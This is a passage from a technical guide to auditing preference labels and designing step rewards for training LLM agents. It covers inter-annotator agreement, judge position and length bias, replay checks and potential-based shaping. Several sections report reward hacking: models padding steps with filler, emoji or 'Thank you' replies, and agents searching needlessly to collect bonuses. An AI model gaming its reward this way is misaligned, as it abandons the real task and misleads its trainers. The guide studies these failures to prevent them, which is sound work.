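Random errors in the labels waste training, and a consistent bias can teach an agent to exploit its reward. A developer can find many of these errors and biases before training by relabelling a sample, replaying some steps, and checking whether an irrelevant trait predicts the labels. Each check depends on something that could be wrong, such as the annotators, the simulation or a second model, so using several is worthwhile.

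### Labelling a sample twice

The audit starts with two people who label the same sample of steps or pairs separately. Some of their agreement will be luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two people agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. If they agree on 80% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, κ = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If both call 90% of the steps good, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so 80% agreement gives a κ of −0.11. Small samples also make κ uncertain. If 100 pairs give a κ of 0.6, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.76.

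Agreement on real preference data can be low. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers. If chance agreement was 50%, these figures correspond to κ values of about 0.26 and 0.45.

Annotators should label at least part of the sample without seeing a model's suggestions. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), annotators saw labels suggested by three language models, and pairs of annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps (κ = 0.767). When a separate group labelled 100 of the trajectories without suggestions, their labels matched the originals on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mainly made the work easier. The suggestions may also have influenced the labels somewhat, because we would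 expect an annotator to agree more often with labels settled by discussion than with one other person's, but agreement was lower.

Labelling the same items more than once reveals careless work and unclear questions, and reading the disagreements usually shows which caused them. It doesn't reveal a bias that the annotators share, such as a preference for longer reasoning, because annotators with the same bias can agree perfectly.

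### Reversing the order of each pair

If a language model chose the winner in each preference pair, the developer should ask it again with the order swapped and count how often it picks the same winner. A judge that picks at random will choose the same winner about 50% of the time, and one that always picks whichever side comes first will never do so.

Suppose the verdict changed in 30 pairs. If the judge picked the side shown first both times in 25 of them, it has a position bias. If it picked the side shown first in 15 and the side shown second in the other 15, the two sides are probably hard for it to tell apart. In either case, the developer shouldn't keep the first verdict as a firm label. Swapping the order doesn't reveal a judge's preference for length, because the same side is longer in both orders.

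### Replaying steps from restored states

Replays test a label against what happens next. Before comparing different actions, the developer needs to know how much identical replays differ. For about 50 steps, they can restore the state before the step, repeat the same action, and run two batches of n rollouts at different times. If only the model's random sampling separates the batches, the difference between their success rates has a standard deviation of

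√( 2p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the success rate. With p = 0.5 and n = 32, this is 0.125. A much larger spread means that restoring the state didn't restore everything, and the developer should fix this before trusting any replay.

The next step is to replay both sides of a random sample of pairs. Eight rollouts per side are too few to show which side of a single pair is better, but averaging over 100 pairs, which takes 1,600 rollouts, reduces the standard error of the difference from about 0.25 to 0.025. If the labelled winners succeed 10 percentage points more often on average, the labels are clearly better than chance, though the developer still can't tell which ones are wrong.

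Replays have three weaknesses:

- They can't show harm that the outcome check ignores, such as an unwanted purchase that the agent later cancels.
- They depend on how well the current agent recovers from mistakes.
- They show no difference between two actions if the agent fails after both.

### Comparing several reward models

Preference strength, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures how strongly a group of reward models supports each label. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. For pair i and model m, the margin is

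dᵢₘ = rₘ(winnerᵢ) − rₘ(loserᵢ)

and the mean and spread over M models are

μᵢ = (1/M) Σₘ dᵢₘ

σᵢ = √( (1/M) Σₘ (dᵢₘ − μᵢ)² )

A mean well above zero supports the label, a mean near zero suggests an ambiguous pair, and a mean below zero suggests a wrong label. A large spread means the models disagree about the size of the gap.

In Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless chat responses, about 25% of training pairs had a mean margin below zero. One ambiguous pair had a mean margin of 0.0027. The user had asked for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asked what kind of running the user was interested in, and the other asked what kind of program they wanted.

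Wang and colleagues compared the labels on held-out pairs with GPT-4's choices. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the labels in the 500 pairs with the highest means, 54.4% in pairs with means near zero, and 16.4% in the 500 pairs with the lowest means. They also divided the training data into ten groups by mean and trained a new reward model on each. On held-out pairs, models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than guessing, and models trained on the next two were right about half the time. Reversing the labels in the two lowest groups made those groups useful for training. The group with the highest means didn't produce the best model, because the model quickly learned superficial patterns, but soft labels improved it.

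This method's weakness is that all ten models learn from the same labels. If the judge favours extra tool calls, all ten will probably learn to favour them. A pair correctly labelled in favour of a short attempt may then get a negative mean, and reversing its label would make the bias worse. A developer should therefore use negative means to choose pairs for relabelling, not to reverse labels automatically. It is also better to score each pair with models that didn't train on it, since a model can memorise a wrong label.

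### Pairs that are too similar for DPO

Training with DPO can make the preferred response less likely even when the pair is labelled correctly. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can still fall if the rejected response's probability drops faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. When they trained a small model to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely.

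They predict the effect with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨S⁺, S⁻⟩ − ‖S⁺‖²

S⁺ is the sum of the vectors that the model computes before each token of the winning response, and S⁻ is the same sum for the losing response. The first term of the score is the inner product of S⁺ and S⁻, which is large when they point the same way. For example, if S⁺ = (3, 1) and S⁻ = (4, 0), the score is 12 − 10 = 2. If S⁻ is instead (0, 2), the score is 2 − 10 = −8. A higher score predicts more displacement.

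When Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of preference pairs with different CHES scores, the groups with higher scores showed more displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict displacement. CHES tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, so they filtered pairs with a version that corrects for length.

In one experiment, preference training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests instead reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training pairs consisted of the model's own responses, and in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the drop, and keeping up to 15% gave similar results. Adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the winning responses also prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal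 rate more.

Discarding 85% to 95% of the data loses a lot, and for agents the most similar pairs may be the most useful, as with the choice between 66 x 66 and 60 x 60. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against filtering out difficult pairs and instead trains on pairs in order of difficulty. It also reports that computing CHES scores for a standard chat dataset took about 50 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 20 minutes for ranking the pairs by their DPO loss. A developer who trains a separate PRM to output scores doesn't have to worry about the winners' probabilities falling, because the PRM only ranks actions. With DPO, the developer can keep the close pairs and monitor those probabilities.

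### Predicting the label from length

A very simple model can reveal whether the labels follow length or the number of steps:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( w × (L_A − L_B) )

L is the number of tokens, steps or tool calls on each side of the pair. The developer fits w on part of the data and measures accuracy on the rest. If length and preference were unrelated, accuracy on 1,000 test pairs would rarely exceed 53%. The developer can repeat the test with other traits, such as formatting or which model wrote each side.

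High accuracy doesn't prove that the labels are biased, since a shorter shopping attempt may really be better. To check for bias, the developer can repeat the test on pairs of equally good attempts, such as two that bought the same product in the same number of clicks but with reasoning of different lengths. If length still predicts the winner, the judge is biased.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of bias in judges of agents. When a task needed no tools, the judges often preferred an agent that called them anyway to one that answered directly. The judges also rewarded agents for retrying a failed call without changing it.

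The developer should repeat the length test after any filtering. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* reports that the pairs its method selected were much longer on average than those in the full dataset. Extra length in both responses is harmless in itself, but a filter can also change the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses.

### Cross-checking with an independent reward model

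A reward model trained on other data can help check a dataset's preference labels because it hasn't learned from that dataset's errors. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used one to check five public preference datasets for chat and code. In four of them, the model gave a higher score to the response labelled as better in only 70% to 80% of pairs. It agreed with the labels more often in the fifth, which contains only code, possibly because mistakes in code are easier to see. In HelpSteer, one of the chat datasets, the two responses in most pairs had nearly equal scores.

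These percentages aren't the share of correct labels, because the reward model makes mistakes too. If a share a of the labels is right, the reward model is right on a share c of pairs, and their errors are independent, then

agreement = ac + (1 − a)(1 − c)

A reward model that is 90% accurate will agree with 82% of the labels in a dataset where 90% are right, and with 66% where 70% are right. FsfairX, the reward model that Djuhera and colleagues used, was right on only 61.7% of the agent trajectory pairs in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. At that accuracy, agreement on the same two datasets would be 59% and 55%, which are hard to tell apart in a small sample. A developer therefore needs to measure the reward model's accuracy on some agent pairs with trusted labels before using it to check a dataset.

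Djuhera and colleagues also built a new dataset from the five. Their first version kept only pairs with a well-written prompt and a high-scoring winner that the reward model preferred. It raised a Llama model's average over 14 benchmarks by only 0.2 points over the best original dataset, and lowered its results on code and instruction following. They then restored about 20,000 of the removed pairs, mostly mathematics and code. The gain rose to 2.1 points, and the dataset was still 30% smaller than the best original. The reward model also preferred the winners in the restored mathematics and code pairs, so the strict limits on prompt quality and score caused the weak first result. A developer should count how many pairs of each kind remain after every filter.

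### How accurate step scorers are on agents

If a model supplies the labels or serves as the checker, a public benchmark gives a first idea of its accuracy. AgentProcessBench contains 1,000 trajectories and 8,509 steps with human labels. Five language models produced the trajectories by answering questions, doing web research, calling software functions and helping customers. The labels are:

- **+1** for a correct step that clearly advances the task.
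- **0** for a reasonable step with little or unclear effect, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be broken.
- **−1** for a wrong or harmful step, including repeating a failed action without a real change.

After a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects it or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. If a shopping agent misreads 66 inches as 60, its otherwise sensible search for 60-inch shades counts as wrong. This rule suits a developer who wants to know whether an attempt has gone off course, but it is less suitable for giving credit to single steps, because the search is marked wrong even though the agent made the mistake earlier.

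Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models. The table shows the share of steps each model labelled correctly, and the share of trajectories in which it found the first mistake or correctly reported that there was none.

| Model | Steps labelled correctly | First mistake found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
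| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 (best open model under 100 billion parameters) | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 54.4% | 42.1% |

The step counts and label shares that Fan and colleagues publish imply that about 63% of all steps are +1, so a scorer that labeled every step +1 would beat the Llama model in the first column. Newer models may do better than any of these, but a developer should compare them with the same baseline.

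Exploratory steps are the hardest to label. Models often labelled neutral steps as +1 and had trouble distinguishing reasonable exploration from useless repetition. Only about 5% of steps are neutral, so a scorer could get all of them wrong and still reach about 95% accuracy. Developers who care about exploration should measure accuracy on neutral steps separately and check the average score for each kind of action, as in the decision-model experiments on WebShop. The models' accuracy at finding the first mistake also fell by 11 to 22 points on the longest quarter of trajectories.

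Wang and colleagues' benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, tests comparisons of whole trajectories instead. Its 1,171 pairs cover planning, recovering from errors, refusing unsafe requests, and recognising when no tool can help. A panel of three language model judges scored each trajectory from 1 to 5. Near-miss pairs differ by one point in the panel's median score, and easy pairs differ by at least two. The "easy" and "hard" categories in the published results describe the length and complexity of planning tasks, not these score differences.

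The best model tested, Qwen-Plus, chose correctly 69.96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached 84.6% on easy single-turn planning and 68.8% on hard multi-turn planning. When the input exceeded about 32,000 tokens, several judges did worse than guessing. Wang and colleagues gave each comparing judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results, so position bias doesn't explain these scores. Two people judged a sample of the pairs and agreed with each other with κ values of 0.71 to 0.86, but these values don't show whether they agreed with the panel's labels.

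Models that are more accurate on the benchmark also seem to be better at choosing among attempts. Wang and colleagues used several of the models to pick one of four attempts at function-calling tasks. Qwen-Plus raised the overall score from 48.7 to 55.1, while a judge with near-chance accuracy on the benchmark raised it only to 49.4.

A score can be useful for choosing good attempts and still produce poor preference pairs, because DPO also depends on which attempts are rejected. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) compares DPO training on pairs from five ranking rules. A measure of the contrast between the chosen and rejected attempts had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the trained models' performance, while the number of pairs a rule shared with a reference rule had a correlation of −0.60. Five rules are too few to be conclusive, but the result is a good reason to do a short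 training run on the actual pairs.

### Testing the reward model with rewording and rankings

The developer can also test whether a reward model changes its mind when only the wording changes. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls a preference unstable if

R(winner) > R(loser), but R(reworded winner) < R(reworded loser)

even though the rewording kept the meaning and the true preference. In one test, adding a warning to a correct answer and the sentence "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to a wrong one reversed the reward model's choice.

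The paper detects such cases with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The detector takes the absolute difference between the two responses' features and passes it to a small classifier:

P(reversed) = σ( MLP( |z_winner − z_loser| ) )

The detector was 94.6% accurate on paraphrased chat responses with an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model. The same classifier was 50.9% accurate, about chance, when it used the model's ordinary activations. The detector learned from examples of each kind of rewording in chat responses, so it may miss the instabilities that matter for an agent. It also detects inputs that make the reward model unstable, not wrong labels. A simpler test for most developers is to rewrite an agent's reasoning, leave its clicks unchanged, and count how often the ranking reverses.

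Another test asks whether the reward ranks whole policies correctly. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues introduced a metric for this, the policy preference alignment coefficient (PPAC), at a 2026 conference. It starts with a policy that imitates the rejected trajectories and improves it in stages towards the one that produced the preferred trajectories. This gives a series of policies whose correct order is known. The metric then ranks them by their total reward under the reward function being tested:

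PPAC = (1/N) Σᵢ ρ(reward's ranking from start state i, correct ranking)

N is the number of trajectory pairs, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. For five policies, swapping the best two gives ρ = 0.9.

The next table gives results on a grid puzzle in which an agent must find a key and open a door. The older metric, TAC, checks only comparisons between preferred and rejected trajectories.

| Reward function | TAC | PPAC |
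|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| True reward with potential-based shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Small bonus for an irrelevant goal | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Large bonus for an irrelevant goal | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Same reward for every step | −1.00 | −0.94 |

TAC gave a perfect score to a reward that would mislead the agent, because the reward scored the right trajectory higher in each pair. Pair accuracy alone can therefore miss a bad reward. PPAC detected the problem both in this case and on a simulated running robot, but these are its only tests. It assumes that all the preferred trajectories come from one optimal policy, and it becomes unreliable when there are too few trajectories to estimate that policy's values.

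A developer with a reliable outcome check can apply the same idea more directly by using it to measure the success rate of each saved checkpoint of an agent. The developer can then add up the step rewards for each checkpoint's attempts and see whether the totals rank the checkpoints in the same order as their success rates.

### A worked audit of 1,000 pairs

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has 1,000 step pairs from WebShop, and a language model judge has picked a winner in each. The step with longer reasoning wins in 62% of the pairs.

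1. **Repeat labelling.** Two people label 100 pairs and agree on 84. With 50% agreement expected by chance, κ = 0.68, so the question is clear enough to continue.
2. **Order.** The judge picks the same winner in both orders for 780 pairs and changes its choice for 220.
3. **Equal results.** In 150 pairs, both actions lead to the same page with the same options selected. They include 90 of the 780 consistent pairs, and in 72 of those the judge preferred the longer reasoning. That is a clear length bias, so the developer marks all 150 as ties.
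4. **Independent reward model.** The developer first confirms on the 100 human-labelled pairs that a second reward model is reasonably accurate. It agrees with the judge on 600 of the remaining 690 consistent pairs and disagrees on 90.
5. **Replay noise.** Two batches of 32 identical replays differ by about as much as chance predicts, so the environment restores states properly.
6. **Disputed pairs.** The developer replays the 90 disputed pairs and the remaining 160 order-dependent ones, with 32 rollouts per side. A gap of at least 0.25 in success rate settles a pair. For an order-dependent pair, the original label is the judge's first choice.

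| Group | Pairs | Keep | Relabel | Tie | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions have the same result | 150 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Consistent judge, second model agrees | 600 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistent judge, second model disagrees | 90 | 35 | 30 | 0 | 25 |
| Judge's choice depends on order | 160 | 40 | 35 | 0 | 85 |
| Total | 1,000 | 675 | 65 | 150 | 110 |

The developer drops the 110 unsettled pairs instead of calling them ties, because a measured gap below 0.25 doesn't show that two actions are equally good. Some settled labels will still be wrong. If the two actions were equally good in 100 of the replayed pairs, about six of those pairs would get a label by chance.

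Replaying the 250 pairs takes 16,000 rollouts. A developer who can't run that many could drop all 250 and keep the 600 labelled pairs and 150 ties, but this would remove many of the close decisions that the agent most needs to learn.

The 600 pairs on which both models agree could still reflect a shared bias, so the developer replays a random 100 of them with eight rollouts per side. The winners succeed 12 percentage points more often, with a standard error of 2.5 points, so the labels are informative on average. The developer then repeats the length test on the 740 labelled pairs, and the side with longer reasoning now wins 54% of the time. This remaining preference is small, and training on the 150 ties will counteract it wherever their two sides differ in length.

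## Combining step rewards with the outcome reward

Adding step rewards to the outcome reward changes the total that the agent learns to maximise. If the step rewards can add up to more than the reward for success, the agent may learn to collect them and neglect the task, even when each one looks sensible on its own.

### How a search bonus changes the task

Suppose a shopping agent gets 1 for a correct purchase and 0.1 for every search, and has at most 30 steps.

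| Behaviour | Search bonus | Outcome reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 searches, then the correct purchase | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 30 searches, no purchase | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 26 searches, then the correct purchase | 2.6 | 1 | 3.6 |

The last row leaves four steps for opening the listing, picking the size, picking the colour and buying. An agent that always buys the right product would therefore get the most reward by making as many needless searches as possible first. Using those four steps to buy also means giving up 0.4 in search bonuses, so buying only raises the expected reward if it succeeds more than 40% of the time. The small model that Fan and colleagues trained on WebShop started with a 4.4% success rate, so with this bonus it would have received more reward by never buying.

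A smaller bonus solves only part of the problem. At 0.03 per search, 30 searches earn 0.9, so every correct purchase earns more than every failure. But the agent still earns more by searching more, since a correct purchase after 26 searches earns 1.78 and the same purchase after five earns 1.15.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of step reward that avoids both problems. The trainer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

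F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F never changes which policy is best, whatever potential the trainer chooses. They also proved that this form is necessary. Apart from rescaling the original reward, any other change can make a worse policy the best one in some environments.

The proof depends on the added terms cancelling. With γ = 1, they sum over an attempt to

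[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

All attempts at a task begin in the same state s₀. If the trainer also gives every final state a potential of 0, the sum is −Φ(s₀) for every attempt, so the ranking of attempts doesn't change. The discounted terms cancel the same way when γ is below 1.

Rewards for changes in potential also cancel out when the agent returns to an earlier state. If a results page has a potential of 0.1 and the right listing has 0.3, opening the listing earns +0.2 and going back earns −0.2, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the loop. With the search bonus, it would earn another 0.1 each time it searched again.

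Suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 0.3 on the right listing, 0.5 after the agent picks the size, and 0.7 after it also picks the colour. These steps earn 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The purchase earns 1 for success and −0.7 for the drop to the final potential of 0, so the whole attempt earns 1. An attempt that reaches 0.7 and then hits the turn limit must also lose the 0.7. If the trainer's code stops the attempt without subtracting it, the agent keeps 0.7 for picking the right options and never buying.

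Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can change how quickly the agent finds that policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms that learn Q-values, adding shaping rewards leads to the same updates as using the potential to set the initial Q-values. The potential is therefore like a first guess that training can correct.

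In policy gradient methods, the shaping rewards from step t onwards sum to −Φ(sₜ), so the potential acts as a baseline. A good potential reduces noise, just as an accurate estimate of V does. However, shaping has no effect in ordinary GRPO, which uses only each attempt's total reward. Shaping changes every total in a group by the same −Φ(s₀), which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Shaping can help only with an algorithm that gives different steps different credit, such as PPO.

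### Which agent rewards meet the condition

| Step reward | Potential-based shaping? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed bonus for each search, or for each executable action as in SPA-RL | No | The total grows with the number of steps |
| The decision model's credit in DM-PRM | No | No later step takes back the credit for a high-scoring one |
| TRCA's reward for meeting a condition the first time | No | The agent can't earn it twice, but keeps it at the end |
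| The change in the predicted chance of success, which Xi and colleagues call progress | Yes, if the trainer adds it to the outcome reward and sets the final potential to 0 | It is a difference between two potentials |
| GRAFT's γV(s′) − V(s) | It has the right form, but GRAFT uses it differently | GRAFT uses each difference as the step's whole advantage, so later terms can't cancel it |
| iStar's implicit step reward | Only in an ideal case | See below |

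If iStar's PRM were the best policy for the true reward with a KL penalty, and each action had only one possible result, then by Oh and colleagues' formula its log-ratio would equal that reward plus a shaping term with V* as the potential. But a PRM trained on a limited number of pairs won't be that policy, and iStar also rescales the log-ratios before using them.

A step reward that fails the condition can still be useful, as DM-PRM and iStar show. But the theorem then doesn't rule out a conflict between the step rewards and the task, so the trainer has to check for one by measuring task success separately.

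### When the potential is a learned estimate

The theorem holds even for a very inaccurate potential, as long as the terms cancel. If a PRM supplies the potential, its errors add noise and slow training but don't change the goal. With several common shortcuts, however, those errors can change the goal.

One shortcut is to credit each step only with its own shaping term. Suppose the PRM overrates a certain page by 0.3. The step that opens the page gets 0.3 too much, and the next step gets 0.3 too little. These errors would cancel in the credit for opening the page if the trainer added up the rewards from that step onward. With the shortcut they don't cancel, so the agent learns to visit overrated pages. GRAFT uses this shortcut and therefore relies on accurate value estimates.

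Changing individual terms also breaks the cancellation. If the trainer replaces negative shaping rewards with 0, opening a listing still adds 0.2 but going back subtracts nothing, so the agent can gain reward by repeating the loop. Replacing the PRM during an attempt has a similar effect, because the terms then come from two different potentials. Updating it between rounds is safer, since each attempt uses a single version.

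Leaving out the outcome reward is a larger change. If the trainer also keeps the final potential, the attempt's total reward is Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the agent learns to end in states that the PRM rates highly, even when those ratings are wrong.

### Choosing the weight and when to normalise

Most methods for agents use step rewards that don't cancel out, so their size relative to the outcome reward matters. For example, in a group of four shopping attempts with a bonus of 0.1 per search, the trainer can add the bonuses to the outcome reward and then normalise the total over the group, or normalise each reward over the group and then add them.

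| Attempt | Search bonus | Outcome | Advantage, add then normalise | Advantage, normalise then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 searches, right purchase | 0.5 | 1 | +0.12 | +1.15 |
| 30 searches, no purchase | 3.0 | 0 | +1.59 | +1.15 |
| 5 searches, wrong purchase (two attempts) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.86 | −1.15 |

If the step and outcome rewards are added before normalising, the one with the larger spread dominates. Normalising each reward before adding puts them on the same scale, but in this example it gives endless searching the same advantage as the right purchase. With a weight of 0.3 on the normalised search bonus, the right purchase gets an advantage of +1.56 and endless searching gets −0.06.

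As with SWE-TRACE's rubric, when every attempt fails, the search bonus alone determines what the agent learns, whatever its weight. Normalising the bonus separately can also magnify meaningless differences. If the search bonuses in a group were 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the last attempt would get a normalised bonus of +1.73. To limit this effect, DM-PRM never divides by less than 0.1.

The WebShop results for iStar and DM-PRM suggest keeping the two signals separate and testing the weight in each new environment.

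### Needless steps in mathematics

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, ran into the search-bonus problem in mathematics. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, adding a PRM's score for every step to the reward for a correct answer. The model learned to write many correct but unnecessary steps, and eventually steps that contained only a word or an emoji. One solution earned 146, although a correct answer was worth only 5. The PRM gave some of the meaningless steps scores of only 0.1 to 0.2, but these added up when the model wrote enough steps.

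The training labels help explain this. Gao and colleagues labelled a step as correct if any of eight continuations from it reached the right answer. A needless step usually leaves the right answer within reach, so training did little to make the PRM score it low.

They proposed two remedies. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces anything above 0 with 0:

rₖ′ = min(rₖ − η, 0)

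With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0 and one that scores 0.5 gets −0.4, so extra steps can never raise the total.

Delta replaces most scores with the difference between a step's score and the next one's:

rₖ′ = rₖ − rₖ₊₁

Each step before the second-to-last gets a reward equal to its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the outcome reward. For any step k before the last, the later scores cancel, so the rewards from that step onwards add up to its score rₖ plus the outcome reward. Each of these steps therefore gets credit for its own score but not for the scores of later steps.

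Delta isn't potential-based shaping, because the step rewards in an attempt add up to the score of its first step, which depends on what the model wrote. Delta also still favours safe steps. A correct answer is worth 5, so if a trivial step scores 0.98 and a useful one 0.90, the useful step must raise the chance of a correct answer by at least 1.6 percentage points to make up the difference.

The table shows accuracy on the MATH benchmark, with the model either choosing the most likely token each time or sampling at random.

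| Reward | Most likely token | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| With raw PRM scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| With Clipping | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| With Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| With both | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The remedies prevented the collapse but improved accuracy only slightly over training with the outcome reward alone. Across six models, using both remedies raised accuracy with random sampling by 0.4 to 1.8 points. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, one model did slightly worse.

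Gao and colleagues also scored artificial solutions with repeated steps. Some of these still got a higher total than the original solution when the researchers subtracted a fixed penalty for each step or divided the scores by the number of steps. A trainer who tries either correction on an agent should first add useless steps to some real attempts and check that the total falls.

This result is from 2024. Later methods have used step rewards successfully in training, including iStar and DM-PRM for agents. In mathematics, researchers found other ways to stop the scores from accumulating, but training without any correct answers remained fragile.

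### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that adding up step scores is itself the main cause of this hacking. Their method, PURE, values a solution by its worst step:

maximise E[ min(r₁, …, rₙ) ]

PURE gives every step up to and including the worst one the lowest step reward as its return, and gives later steps 0. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.4 and 0.7. Before subtracting a baseline, the usual sum gives them returns of 2.0, 1.1, 0.3 and 0.7, so even the wrong step gets a positive return. PURE gives them −0.4, −0.4, −0.4 and 0. Adding another step that scores 0.9 would raise the usual sum but leave PURE's minimum unchanged.

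In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight and then adds them as usual:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T)

As the temperature T approaches 0, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score. Cheng and colleagues used T = 0.1.

In tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with the usual sum of step rewards collapsed at step 25, even with an added reward for correct answers. With the minimum, the model averaged 49.3% accuracy over five benchmarks without any reward for correct answers, compared with 48.3% when rewarded only for correct answers. It also took only about 30% of the training steps to reach the same accuracy as that baseline.

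However, the minimum only delayed hacking. By step 270, the model had started to give empty answers or replies such as "Thank you." The PRM scored these highly because its score for each step didn't depend on whether anything followed. Cheng and colleagues saw hacking in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

Checking the answers to 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable and raised average accuracy to 53.3%, 5 points higher than training on correct answers alone. The size of that gain is uncertain because 4.5 of the 5 points come from one small benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The other two models gained 2.7 and 3.8 points.

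The minimum is less suitable for agents that can recover from mistakes. When the human shopper opened the wrong listing, went back and bought the right shades, the wrong click might well have been the worst step. PURE would then use that click's score for the click and every step before it, and give no step credit for the recovery. The minimum could still suit tasks in which one bad action can't be undone.

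*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, similarly warns that reshaping a reward doesn't withstand very strong optimisation, and recommends also limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point.

### Making step rewards depend on the outcome

Another approach is to let the final result change the value of every step. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, did this for search agents. Their method, PPR, trains a language model to score each search against principles such as whether the query is right and whether the agent used the retrieved information correctly. A formula they call ReNorm then combines the step score r̂ with the outcome r_o, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise:

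r = r̂ + r_o − 1

A search that scores 0.8 receives a reward of 0.8 if the final answer is right and −0.2 if it is wrong. No step in a failed attempt can receive a positive reward, so the agent can no longer gain reward by searching endlessly without answering.

Xu and colleagues compared ReNorm with other ways of combining the same scores, using a 3-billion-parameter agent. The table gives the average exact match over three question sets.

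| How PPR combines the rewards | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Raw step scores at each step | 0.384 |
| Step scores rescaled so that their sum lies between 0 and 1 | 0.436 |
| All step scores added to the final reward | 0.446 |
| ReNorm | 0.491 |

Across seven question sets, PPR averaged 0.375 with a 3-billion-parameter agent, compared with 0.327 for the outcome-trained Search-R1. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, PPR's lead over the best outcome-trained method was smaller (0.400 against 0.381).

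ReNorm could encourage padding on longer tasks, because each extra step in a successful attempt still adds to the total reward. If every search scores 0.8 and the correct answer scores 1, a success after five searches earns 5 in total, and a success after 26 searches earns 21.8. The agents in these experiments had at most two or three turns, so they had little opportunity to add unnecessary steps.

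ReNorm can also discourage searching on hard tasks. If a search scores r̂ and the agent succeeds with probability p whether or not it makes that search, the search receives an average reward of r̂ + p − 1. At a success rate of 10%, even a search that scores 0.8 receives an average reward of −0.1. The formula subtracts 1 because it assumes that step scores and outcomes both average one half. Xu and colleagues' general form subtracts the measured averages instead. This works better for agents that rarely succeed, but it allows some steps in failed attempts to earn positive rewards.

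Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build the outcome into the PRM itself. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling or CRM, estimates h(t), the probability that step t makes a correct answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has done so. The probability that the solution is still on track after step t is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Zhang and colleagues use log S(t) as a potential, so each step's reward is

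rₜ = log S(t) − log S(t − 1) = log(1 − h(t))

For example, if three steps have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, their rewards are −0.11, −0.69 and −0.11. The total is log 0.405 ≈ −0.90, where 0.405 is the estimated probability that the answer is correct. The reward for a needless step is at most 0, so the model can't raise its total by adding such steps.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards. The averages below give equal weight to their six mathematics benchmarks.

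| Reward | Without checking answers | With checked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | not applicable | 43.7% |
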